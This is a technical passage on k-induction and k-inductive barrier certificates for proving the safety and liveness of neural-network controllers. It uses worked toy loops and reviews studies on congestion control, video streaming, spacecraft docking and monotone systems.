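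For the modified loop A, whose controller is too weak around x = 2, P = [−2, 2] is not k-inductive for any k. On the ramp between 1.94 and 1.95, each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point near 1.9455 by 21.2. For any given k, a run that starts 0.01/21.2ᵏ⁻¹ above the fixed point is 0.01 above it after k − 1 steps, at about 1.9555. These first k states are all safe, but the next state is 1.2 × 1.9555 − 0.3, or about 2.047, which is outside P.

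The table shows how many safe states come before the exit in the two versions of loop A.

| Initial distance above the fixed point | Modified loop, property \|x\| ≤ 2 | Original loop, property \|x\| ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 | 35 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 72 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6 | 110 |
| 10⁻¹² | 9 | 148 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 11 | 186 |

In the modified loop, the states that make k-induction fail at k = 13 on the positive side fill an interval less than 10⁻¹⁷ wide. Neighbouring double-precision numbers in this range are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a simulation would probably never start from one of these states. Runs from Init = [−1.5, 1.5] do not come near them. The states have no practical importance, but a proof over the real numbers has to cover them.

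Shrinking P to [−1.94, 1.94] solves the problem. This interval contains Init and is inductive for k = 1, with a margin of 0.112. This is consistent with a theorem in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) that a system is safe exactly when it has some K-inductive barrier function. The theorem lets us choose the function, and therefore the set, whereas in plain k-induction P is fixed.

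### Requiring distinct states

For finite systems, Sheeran and colleagues make k-induction complete by requiring all states on the path to be distinct. This requirement is sound because cutting the loops out of a run to an unsafe state leaves a shorter run to the same state. In a system with N states, once k reaches N, no path can contain k distinct safe states followed by an unsafe one, because that would take at least N + 1 states. The inductive step then holds automatically. The number of extra inequalities needed to keep the states distinct grows with the square of the path length.

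Requiring the states on a path to be distinct is useful for circuits with inputs. Suppose that in some unreachable safe state, one input keeps the circuit where it is and another leads to an unsafe state. The circuit can stay in that safe state for any number of steps before it moves to the unsafe one, so plain k-induction fails for every k. The distinctness requirement rules out paths that repeat the safe state.

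A closed loop with a fixed controller has no such choice. If a state repeats, the loop goes through the same cycle forever and never leaves P. Every path that leaves P therefore consists of distinct states, so requiring distinct states removes no counterexamples. In the modified loop A, an escaping path moves further and further from the fixed point and has infinitely many states to pass through. The same paper's stronger version, which admits only shortest paths between two states, does not help either, because a run of a deterministic loop reaches its exit by only one route.

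*Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (2003) points out that many infinite-state systems have no completeness threshold, which is a path length at which finding no violations proves that none exist. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, but [−2, 2] contains about 9 × 10¹⁸ double-precision numbers, so N is too large to be a useful bound on k. The state of a physical plant is also not restricted to those numbers.

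### Analysing one step at a time

Even when some k works, a verifier that uses an over-approximation F may not be able to prove it. The simplest way to check the step is to start with S₀ = P and compute F(S₀). The verifier then takes S₁ = F(S₀) ∩ P, because the step assumes that the next state is also safe. It repeats this up to Sₖ₋₁ and checks whether F(Sₖ₋₁) lies in P. If two consecutive sets are equal, all later sets are the same, so a larger k changes nothing.

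Interval arithmetic makes no progress on loop B. With v between 0 and 1 and u between −1 and 0, the computed next speed lies between −0.1 and 1, and intersecting this range with P gives 0 to 1 again. The upper limit on the speed never falls, so the computed limit on the next position is 1.1 at every step, and every k fails. Interval arithmetic also makes no progress on loop A with P = [−1, 1], because the computed image covers all of P. Splitting P into smaller cells reduces the excess in loop B but doesn't remove it. On the cell 0 ≤ v ≤ w, with w at most 0.1, the computed upper limit on the speed remains w, and the limit on the position remains 1 + 0.1w.

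The triangle relaxation of the ReLU does not stall. If the speed is at most w, for w ≥ 0.1, the upper line of the triangle meets the true control at v = w, and the computed limit on the next speed is exactly w − 0.1. The limits fall from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and so on to 0, and with exact arithmetic k = 11 succeeds with a single cell. Boxes are enough for this k-induction proof because the verifier can assume p ≤ 1 again at every step, although no box is enough to prove loop B safe by ordinary induction. The proof has no margin for error, because if the computed speed is too high by a fixed δ at every step, its limit settles at δ instead of 0, and every k fails.

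Even with exact limits, a verifier that uses boxes sometimes makes no progress. This happens in the two-position version of loop B, with previous position a and current position b. Let P require that both positions lie between 0 and 1 and that b − a lies between 0 and 0.1. The distance b − a shrinks by 0.01 at each step until it is zero, so the cart moves at most nine more times, and k = 10 works. A box, however, records only separate limits on a and b. After one step, the smallest box around the image has a′ between 0 and 1 and b′ between 0 and 1.09. Intersecting this box with P gives all of P again, so repeating the step never shows that the cart has slowed down. The verifier can avoid this by storing a limit on b − a or by analysing several steps together.

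### Analysing k steps together

In a joint analysis, the verifier treats x₀, x₁, …, xₖ as variables of one problem. It links each state to the next through a separate copy of the network and the plant, assumes that x₀ to xₖ₋₁ are safe, and checks whether xₖ can be unsafe. It does not convert the intermediate states to boxes, so it keeps every relation between variables from one step to the next.

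In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) prove that joint ("one-shot") bounds on reachable sets are at least as tight as step-by-step ("recursive") ones if the verifier is separable. A verifier is separable if it describes each layer by its own constraints, which share no auxiliary variables with those of other layers. They prove this by showing that any solution of the joint problem also satisfies the step-by-step problem, which has additional solutions because it lets each step start anywhere in the stored set. Exact mixed-integer methods, the triangle relaxation and backward propagation of linear bounds are all separable.

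Without separability, the result can be reversed. The same authors trained a ReLU network to imitate the Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. When they propagated linear bounds forwards, the joint bounds after two steps were looser than the step-by-step ones, but with backward propagation they were tighter.

Their main experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units approximated the whole closed loop, and the verifier used the triangle relaxation. The step-by-step boxes quickly became too large to be useful, and the plot shows them for only 8 steps, whereas the joint analysis still gave informative bounds after 30. But for 8 steps, the joint analysis took 161.3 seconds of solver time, about 52 times as long as the step-by-step analysis, which took 3.1 seconds. It involved only 4.5 times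 as many copies of the network, since bounding each of the 8 steps from the start requires 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies instead of 8.

In another experiment with the same kind of plant, the verifier used backward propagation, which gives looser bounds than the triangle relaxation. The joint bounds were again tighter and took 2.22 seconds instead of 1.01, but both analyses became too conservative after three steps. A joint analysis avoids the error from storing boxes, but not the errors from relaxing each ReLU. For the oscillator, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the two approaches narrowed when they stored sets with eight directions instead of four, just as a limit on b − a would help in the two-position version of loop B.

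These measurements may not carry over to k-induction. The cart-pole experiments started from small boxes, with the cart's position known to within 0.2 or 0.3 metres. The inductive step of a k-induction proof must start from all of P, which is usually much larger, so more ReLUs can switch and their relaxations are looser from the first time step.

Recent tools mix the two approaches. In FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues call the step-by-step version "concrete" and the joint version "symbolic". The symbolic version gives each step its own copy of the network and plant constraints. A hybrid version first computes boxes step by step, then uses them to bound the variables in the joint problem. On a 50-step car problem with four state variables, the team analysed the first 47 steps in four joint runs of ten steps and one of seven, and the last three backwards from the target or the unsafe states.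 *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a similar compromise, in which the verifier analyses blocks of s steps and stores a box after each block, so no single problem contains more than s copies of the controller.

Backward analysis suits k-induction because the step concerns which safe paths can end in an unsafe state. In loop B, some safe states exit on exactly the tenth step, but none exits on the eleventh. A verifier proves the step for k if it over-approximates the set of states that exit on exactly the k-th step and finds the result empty. FABRIC computes similar backward sets, but only for a fixed horizon. It tightens them by using each computed set as the starting domain for the next attempt. For an aircraft-attitude problem with six state variables and five joint steps, this reduced the volume of the computed set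 from 25,700 to 125. With the smallest of three networks, the running time rose from 78 to 1,166 seconds.

The joint problem contains k copies of the network, which limits how large k can be. Loop B has one ReLU, so the joint problem for k = 11 has 11 ReLUs, with 2,048 combinations of active and inactive units. Only 11 of those combinations occur on actual paths, because a cart that has slowed below 0.1 never speeds up again. A controller with two hidden layers of 32 units would need up to 704 on/off variables for the same k, and its combinations usually wouldn't follow such a simple pattern. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which applies k-induction to trained controllers, compares the task to verifying a significantly larger network.

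## k-induction and k-inductive certificates on neural controllers

The two main experiments that apply k-induction to trained controllers used small networks and a k of at most 12. Most of their proofs concern liveness rather than safety. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as reaching a target. To prove one, the verifier searches for a path of k consecutive states with no good state in it. If no such path exists, every k consecutive states of a run include a good one, so the proof also gives a deadline for reaching one.

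A loop can satisfy a liveness property and still be unsafe. In loop B, at most ten consecutive states have positive speed, so a proof with k = 11 shows that the cart eventually stops. The proof covers every starting position, so it includes the state (1, 0.5), from which the cart stops at 1.15, beyond the wall.

### Congestion control and video streaming

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced the tool whiRL 2.0 in 2021 and applied it to Aurora, a neural network that sets a computer's sending rate. Aurora has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. A positive output raises the rate and a negative output lowers it. The tool lets the measured statistics take any values within fixed ranges at every step, instead of modeling the computer network.

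| Property of Aurora | k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, it eventually raises the rate | 2 | a few seconds |
| In poor conditions, it eventually lowers the rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |

The first proof means that, while conditions stay excellent, Aurora never makes two decisions in a row without raising its rate. Earlier work had already found violations of the related safety property, which requires that Aurora never lower its rate in excellent conditions. The liveness proof does not contradict those violations, because it allows a wrong decision as long as the next one is right.

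In the second property, "poor conditions" means that delays stay low but the computer sends data at least twice as fast as the data arrives. This happens in networks with small buffers, which drop packets instead of holding them. The proof does not cover congestion that shows up as rising delays.

For k = 5, the joint problem contains five copies of the network with 30 inputs each, or 150 in total. The inputs to consecutive copies share nine of their ten time steps, and whiRL 2.0 requires the shared entries to agree, so only 30 + 4 × 3 = 42 of the 150 numbers are free. This excludes paths that jump between unrelated histories, although a path can still begin with a history that no run produces.

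For each k, the tool first searches for a violation within k steps of an initial state and then tries the inductive proof. If neither succeeds, it increases k. It can also search for bounds by bisection, such as the largest rate decrease that Aurora can order in excellent conditions. The search lowers a trial bound if the verifier finds an input whose output is at or below it, and raises the bound if the verifier proves that no such input exists. It stops when the lowest bound that an input reached and the highest bound that the verifier ruled out are closer than a chosen precision. The search took a few seconds.

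The whiRL 2.0 paper calls the results invariants, but they describe single decisions and are not inductive sets of the closed loop. They did show that several copies of Aurora, trained on the same data to a similar reward, differed in when they failed to lower the sending rate. Some failed only when the highest past ratio of sending to arrival rate was at least twice the lowest. For others, the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

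The only safety property that the tool proved by k-induction concerns Pensieve, a network that picks the resolution of the next piece of a video. The tool proved that the network never ranks the highest resolution first when the viewer has four seconds of video left and each four-second piece takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The proof also assumes that the eight recorded download times are all equal, which is rare in practice. It used k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. With k = 1 the tool examines one decision at a time, so the result is little evidence of how well k-induction handles longer paths.

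The user can also have whiRL 2.0 ignore some inputs by letting them take any value. A counterexample found under this abstraction may be spurious, in which case the tool returns to the original question. The case studies report no spurious counterexamples. The Aurora proofs did not use abstraction, but the tool did use it for DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster. For a queue of identical jobs, it proved within seconds that DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. This is a fault, because DeepRM should wait when no resources are free.

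### The docking spacecraft

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, applied k-induction to the docking problem for which the same group had trained certificates. Let D be the spacecraft's distance from the target, |x| + |y|, and let V be the sum of the magnitudes of its two velocities. They proved that, for a suitable k and a small ε > 0, at least one of two things is true after k steps:

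- D has fallen by more than ε;
- V has fallen by more than ε.

If D never fell, V would have to fall by ε repeatedly until it became negative, which is impossible. The spacecraft must therefore move closer to the target at some point. This progress property was chosen because D alone does not always decrease.

The proof covers positions with |x| and |y| up to 25 metres and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Mandal and colleagues began with 25 subregions and split those on which the verifier Marabou timed out, ending with 71. For each subregion, Marabou tried increasing values of k, from 1 to at most 20. It succeeded on all 71, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The median time was 1.76 seconds and the longest was 72 minutes. Unlike in plain k-induction, a proof for one k does not imply a proof for every larger k, because D can be lower after three steps and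 higher again after four.

The subregions near the target needed the most splitting and time, probably because D and V are both small there and have little room to fall. A spacecraft at rest at the target has D = V = 0, so neither can fall and the property fails for every k. The checked regions must therefore leave out at least a small area around the target.

With the original network, the verification failed in many regions for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts about 0.7 metres from the target, almost at rest, moves steadily away and turns round only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues changed the design before training again:

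- they cut the hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and replaced the smooth tanh units with ReLUs;
- they removed the current speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs;
- they started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and required a closer approach;
- they rewarded reductions in D, the same distance that the proof uses.

The new reward is the change in 2·2^(−D/5) + 2·2^(−D/0.5) from one step to the next. Moving from D = 1 to D = 0.5 earns 0.62, about 19 times as much as moving from 10.5 to 10. The retrained spacecraft flies almost straight to the target. The study made all the changes together, so it does not show which of them made the proof possible.

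The progress property does not imply that the spacecraft arrives. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a loop alternates between two states, one with D = 5 and V = 0.1, the other with D = 4.9 and V = 0.2. From the first state D falls by 0.1, and from the second V falls by 0.1. The property holds at both states with k = 1, but the spacecraft never gets closer than 4.9.

Mandal and colleagues leave a further property for future work: whenever one step reduces D, D falls by at least ε within some k steps. As they write it, this property would not guarantee arrival at the goal either, because the alternating loop satisfies it. D falls by 0.1 from the first state, and the condition does not apply to the second because a step from there does not reduce D. Arrival would be guaranteed if a single non-negative quantity, such as a weighted sum of D and V, fell by ε within k steps from every state outside the goal.

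The argument also applies the property repeatedly along a run, but the study does not prove that runs stay in the region where Marabou checked it. Nor does the proof establish that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit. It includes states where the spacecraft moves at 0.2 metres per second along both axes, giving a speed of 0.283 metres per second, which is above the limit everywhere in the region.

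A cell-based analysis failed on the same problem. It drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state could move between them in one step. The graph contained cycles even after further splitting, and every cell had a path out of the region. A path in this graph can enter a cell at one state and leave it from another. The k-step check avoids this because it follows a single state throughout.

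### Barrier functions that may rise for a few steps

For safety, one can build k-induction into a barrier certificate. Mahathi Anand and colleagues did this in 2021 for discrete-time systems. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, restate the definition. A function B is a k-inductive barrier certificate if, for some ε ≥ 0,

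- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state,
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε for every state,
- B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state.

A run starts with B ≤ 0. By the third condition, B is at most ε after one step, 2ε after two and (k − 1)ε after k − 1. By the fourth, B is at or below its initial value after k steps. The same argument applies to every later block of k steps, so B never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the run never reaches an unsafe state.

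Loop B shows what this adds. If the wall moves from p = 1 to p = 0.9, the loop is still safe because no run passes 0.55. But ordinary induction can no longer use any inequality of the form p + av ≤ c with a > 0. The only one that worked before, p + v ≤ 1, allows a cart stopped at p = 1, which is now past the wall.

The function B = p + 0.8v − 0.8 is a k-inductive certificate with k = 5 and ε = 0.02. It is at most 0 at the start and above 0.1 past the wall, so it exceeds (k − 1)ε = 0.08 there. In one step B changes by 0.1v + 0.08u, which is at most 0.02. Over five steps from speed v ≥ 0.5, it changes by 0.5v − 0.5, which is never positive. From lower speeds the cart stops within five steps. It moves at most 0.55v while the 0.8v term falls to zero, so B is no higher after five steps in this case either. B increases temporarily in the fastest run.

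| Step | p | v | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |

The limit of 0.08 is pessimistic because it assumes that B rises by the largest possible amount at every step. If the wall were at 0.85, B would be only slightly above 0.05 at some unsafe states, so this certificate would fail even though B never exceeds 0.03 in any run.

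The proof again contains an ordinary inductive set. Let L be the set where B ≤ 0. The fourth condition gives fᵏ(L) ⊆ L, so the union of L, f(L), …, fᵏ⁻¹(L) is inductive. B is at most (k − 1)ε on this union. The engineer has to write down only B, not this more complicated set.

Analysis error remains a problem. At any equilibrium, such as a stopped cart, B(fᵏ(x)) equals B(x) for every k. The fourth condition therefore has no slack there, and a verifier with a fixed error cannot confirm it.

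### Unknown dynamics and noisy sensors

Wooding and colleagues relax the definition by requiring the third condition only where B ≤ (k − 1)ε and the fourth only where B ≤ 0, since the safety argument uses each condition only in that region. Their certificate is a neural network trained in the same train-check-retrain cycle as the docking certificates, but the systems in their experiments have no neural controller.

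The solver that searches for violations needs a formula for the loop. This formula is obtained from data, on the assumption that the next state is a fixed but unknown combination of known terms, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁). With six terms, a single run of seven samples was enough to recover the loop. This requires noise-free data and a list that includes every term that occurs in the loop.

They tested three systems with two state variables each, using k = 2 for a strongly nonlinear system and a pendulum, and k = 3 for a polynomial system. In all three, ε was 0.1 and the solver eventually accepted a certificate. They say k-inductive certificates generally took fewer rounds of training than ordinary ones, but they give no figures for this and do not report running times.

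In each case, they also tested the finished function with k = 1 and found a counterexample. The function therefore fails this stricter test, but another function could still be an ordinary certificate for the system. For the strongly nonlinear system, the counterexample is near the state (0.639, −2), where B rises from about −0.201 to −0.198 with the published rounded coefficients. This breaks the rule that B must not rise, but the state stays well inside the set B ≤ 0, so the counterexample does not show that this set fails to be inductive.

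The same experiment has a gap like the one in the docking study. The definition assumes that the loop never leaves the region of states under study, here the square from −2 to 2 in both variables. But a run from the initial state (1.5, −1) leaves the square on the eleventh step. Both variables keep growing after that, so the run never reaches the unsafe region, although the check inside the square does not prove this.

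Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, do study neural controllers. Random noise disturbs the state that the controller observes, so it may choose its action for a slightly wrong state. Their ordinary certificate must satisfy

B(x′) ≤ (1 − λ)B(x), with 0 < λ ≤ 1,

for every state and every possible disturbance. B may rise towards zero while it is negative, but it must fall wherever it is positive. This rules out some safe loops. A cart that has stopped beyond the wall stays there, so the condition gives B ≤ (1 − λ)B and hence B ≤ 0, while an unsafe state needs B > 0. Loop B therefore has no such certificate if the region under study includes stopped carts beyond the wall, although no run ever gets there.

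If the search for a certificate fails, the method computes bounds on the probability of staying safe. For a lower bound, it looks for a non-negative function B that is at least 1 at unsafe states and does not rise on average from any safe state. The probability of staying safe forever from a state x is then at least 1 − B(x). Zhi and colleagues also define k-inductive versions of their certificates, with weaker conditions. On four standard control problems, these versions reduced verification effort by an average of 25 per cent, a modest gain that concerns effort rather than the range of systems the method can prove safe.

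*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) also deals with random disturbances. It uses several functions instead of one so that each can stay simple. One of them must still not rise on average, but with k-induction this only has to hold every k steps.

Continuous time has no steps to count, so Stanley Bak's *t-barrier certificates* (2018) use a length of time t in place of k. The "Type 2" rule of Gao and colleagues similarly lets the state leave a set temporarily if it returns by a fixed time. Wooding and colleagues list a neural version of t-barrier certificates as future work and expect it to be difficult because the conditions would involve derivatives.

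### Monotone systems and very large k

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses K up to 50,000, where K plays the role of k. Its method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any coordinate of the current state never lowers any coordinate of the next one. The unsafe set must also be upper closed, meaning an unsafe state stays unsafe if any coordinate rises. Loop B meets both requirements, since a cart that starts further ahead or faster is never behind or slower later. The modified loop A, with the weak stretch around x = 2, is not monotone, because its next state drops from 2.1 to 1.912 as x goes from 2.0 to 2.01.

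The certificate uses three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η. For a loop without disturbances, the conditions are:

- B ≤ γ at the first K states of every run;
- B ≥ η at every unsafe state;
- if B ≤ δ at K consecutive states, then B ≤ δ at the next state.

This is plain k-induction applied to the property B ≤ δ. Unlike in the definition by Anand and colleagues, B does not have to return to its earlier value.

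If B is monotone too, the method can check a cell by simulating the loop from two of its corners. At each step, B is lowest on the run from the lowest corner and highest on the run from the highest. The method therefore requires that if B ≤ δ at the first K states from the lowest corner, then B ≤ δ after K steps from the highest. K can be so large because no solver has to handle K copies of a network.

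A model of two road segments shows the benefit of a larger K. The state is the density of cars on each segment, runs start with both densities at most 10, and a density above 40 is unsafe. From (40, 40), the system moves to about (41.7, 37.5), because more cars enter the first segment than the crowded second one can take. The safe set is therefore not inductive. With four cells, the proof failed for K = 1 but succeeded in 0.05 seconds for K = 100, because the congestion has cleared after 100 steps. Adaptive splitting eventually found a proof for K = 1, but it needed 103,000 cells.

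| System | State variables | K | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
| Protein production | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Power-grid oscillators | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Two competing methods either failed to converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory on all four systems. The choice of certificate network also mattered, since two other monotone architectures of about the same size produced no proof within 12 hours for the traffic and population models. Only the oscillator system in this table has a neural controller, which the method trained together with the certificate and forced to be monotone. The results do not show that the method would work for a controller trained without this restriction.

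### What the existence theorem provides

The monotonicity paper treats the theorem mentioned earlier, that every safe system has a K-inductive barrier certificate, as a standard result. The theorem implies that such certificates can in principle prove the safety of any safe loop. The paper's new theorem is that the certificate can also be monotone if the system is monotone and its unsafe set is upper-closed.

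The proof of the new theorem takes the set of reachable states and adds every state that lies below one of them in all coordinates. The function B has one value on this set and a higher value everywhere else. It works for every K, including K = 1, so increasing K does not enlarge the class of systems that have a certificate. A larger K does allow more functions to qualify, including some that are easier to find or check. The construction does not help find a certificate in practice, because it requires the exact reachable set.

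The certificate may also lie outside the chosen template. The function in the proof jumps between values, while a ReLU network is continuous. In the "Zeno" example from the discussion of k-induction, x starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it, while y shrinks towards 0. Suppose the states with x ≥ 1 are unsafe. A certificate B must satisfy B ≤ δ at every reachable state, and if B is continuous, the same bound holds at the limit of those states, (1, 0). But (1, 0) is unsafe, so a certificate must have B ≥ η > δ there. No continuous function, and therefore no ReLU network of any size, can be a certificate for this loop, whatever K is.

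Even when a suitable function exists, the verifier's check may reject it. For Loop B, for example, the theorem guarantees a monotone certificate, and p + v is one if the thresholds are just above 1 and the wall is slightly further back, at p = 1.1. But the corner check fails for every monotone B, every K and every finite division into cells of positive height.

To see why, take the cell that has the stopped cart at p = 0 as its lowest corner. This cart never moves, so B stays at or below δ there. The cell's highest corner is a moving cart at the far end of the cell. The check then requires B ≤ δ after this cart has moved K steps, which takes it into the next cell. Since B is monotone, B ≤ δ also holds for a stopped cart at the same position, and for the stopped cart at the lowest corner of the next cell. The same argument applies to each cell in turn, so after finitely many cells it requires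 B ≤ δ beyond the wall, where B must be at least η.

The check fails because it treats a stopped cart and a moving cart in the same cell as if one could turn into the other. Smaller cells shorten each false movement but never remove it. A larger K does not help either, because the stopped cart stays where it is for any number of steps.
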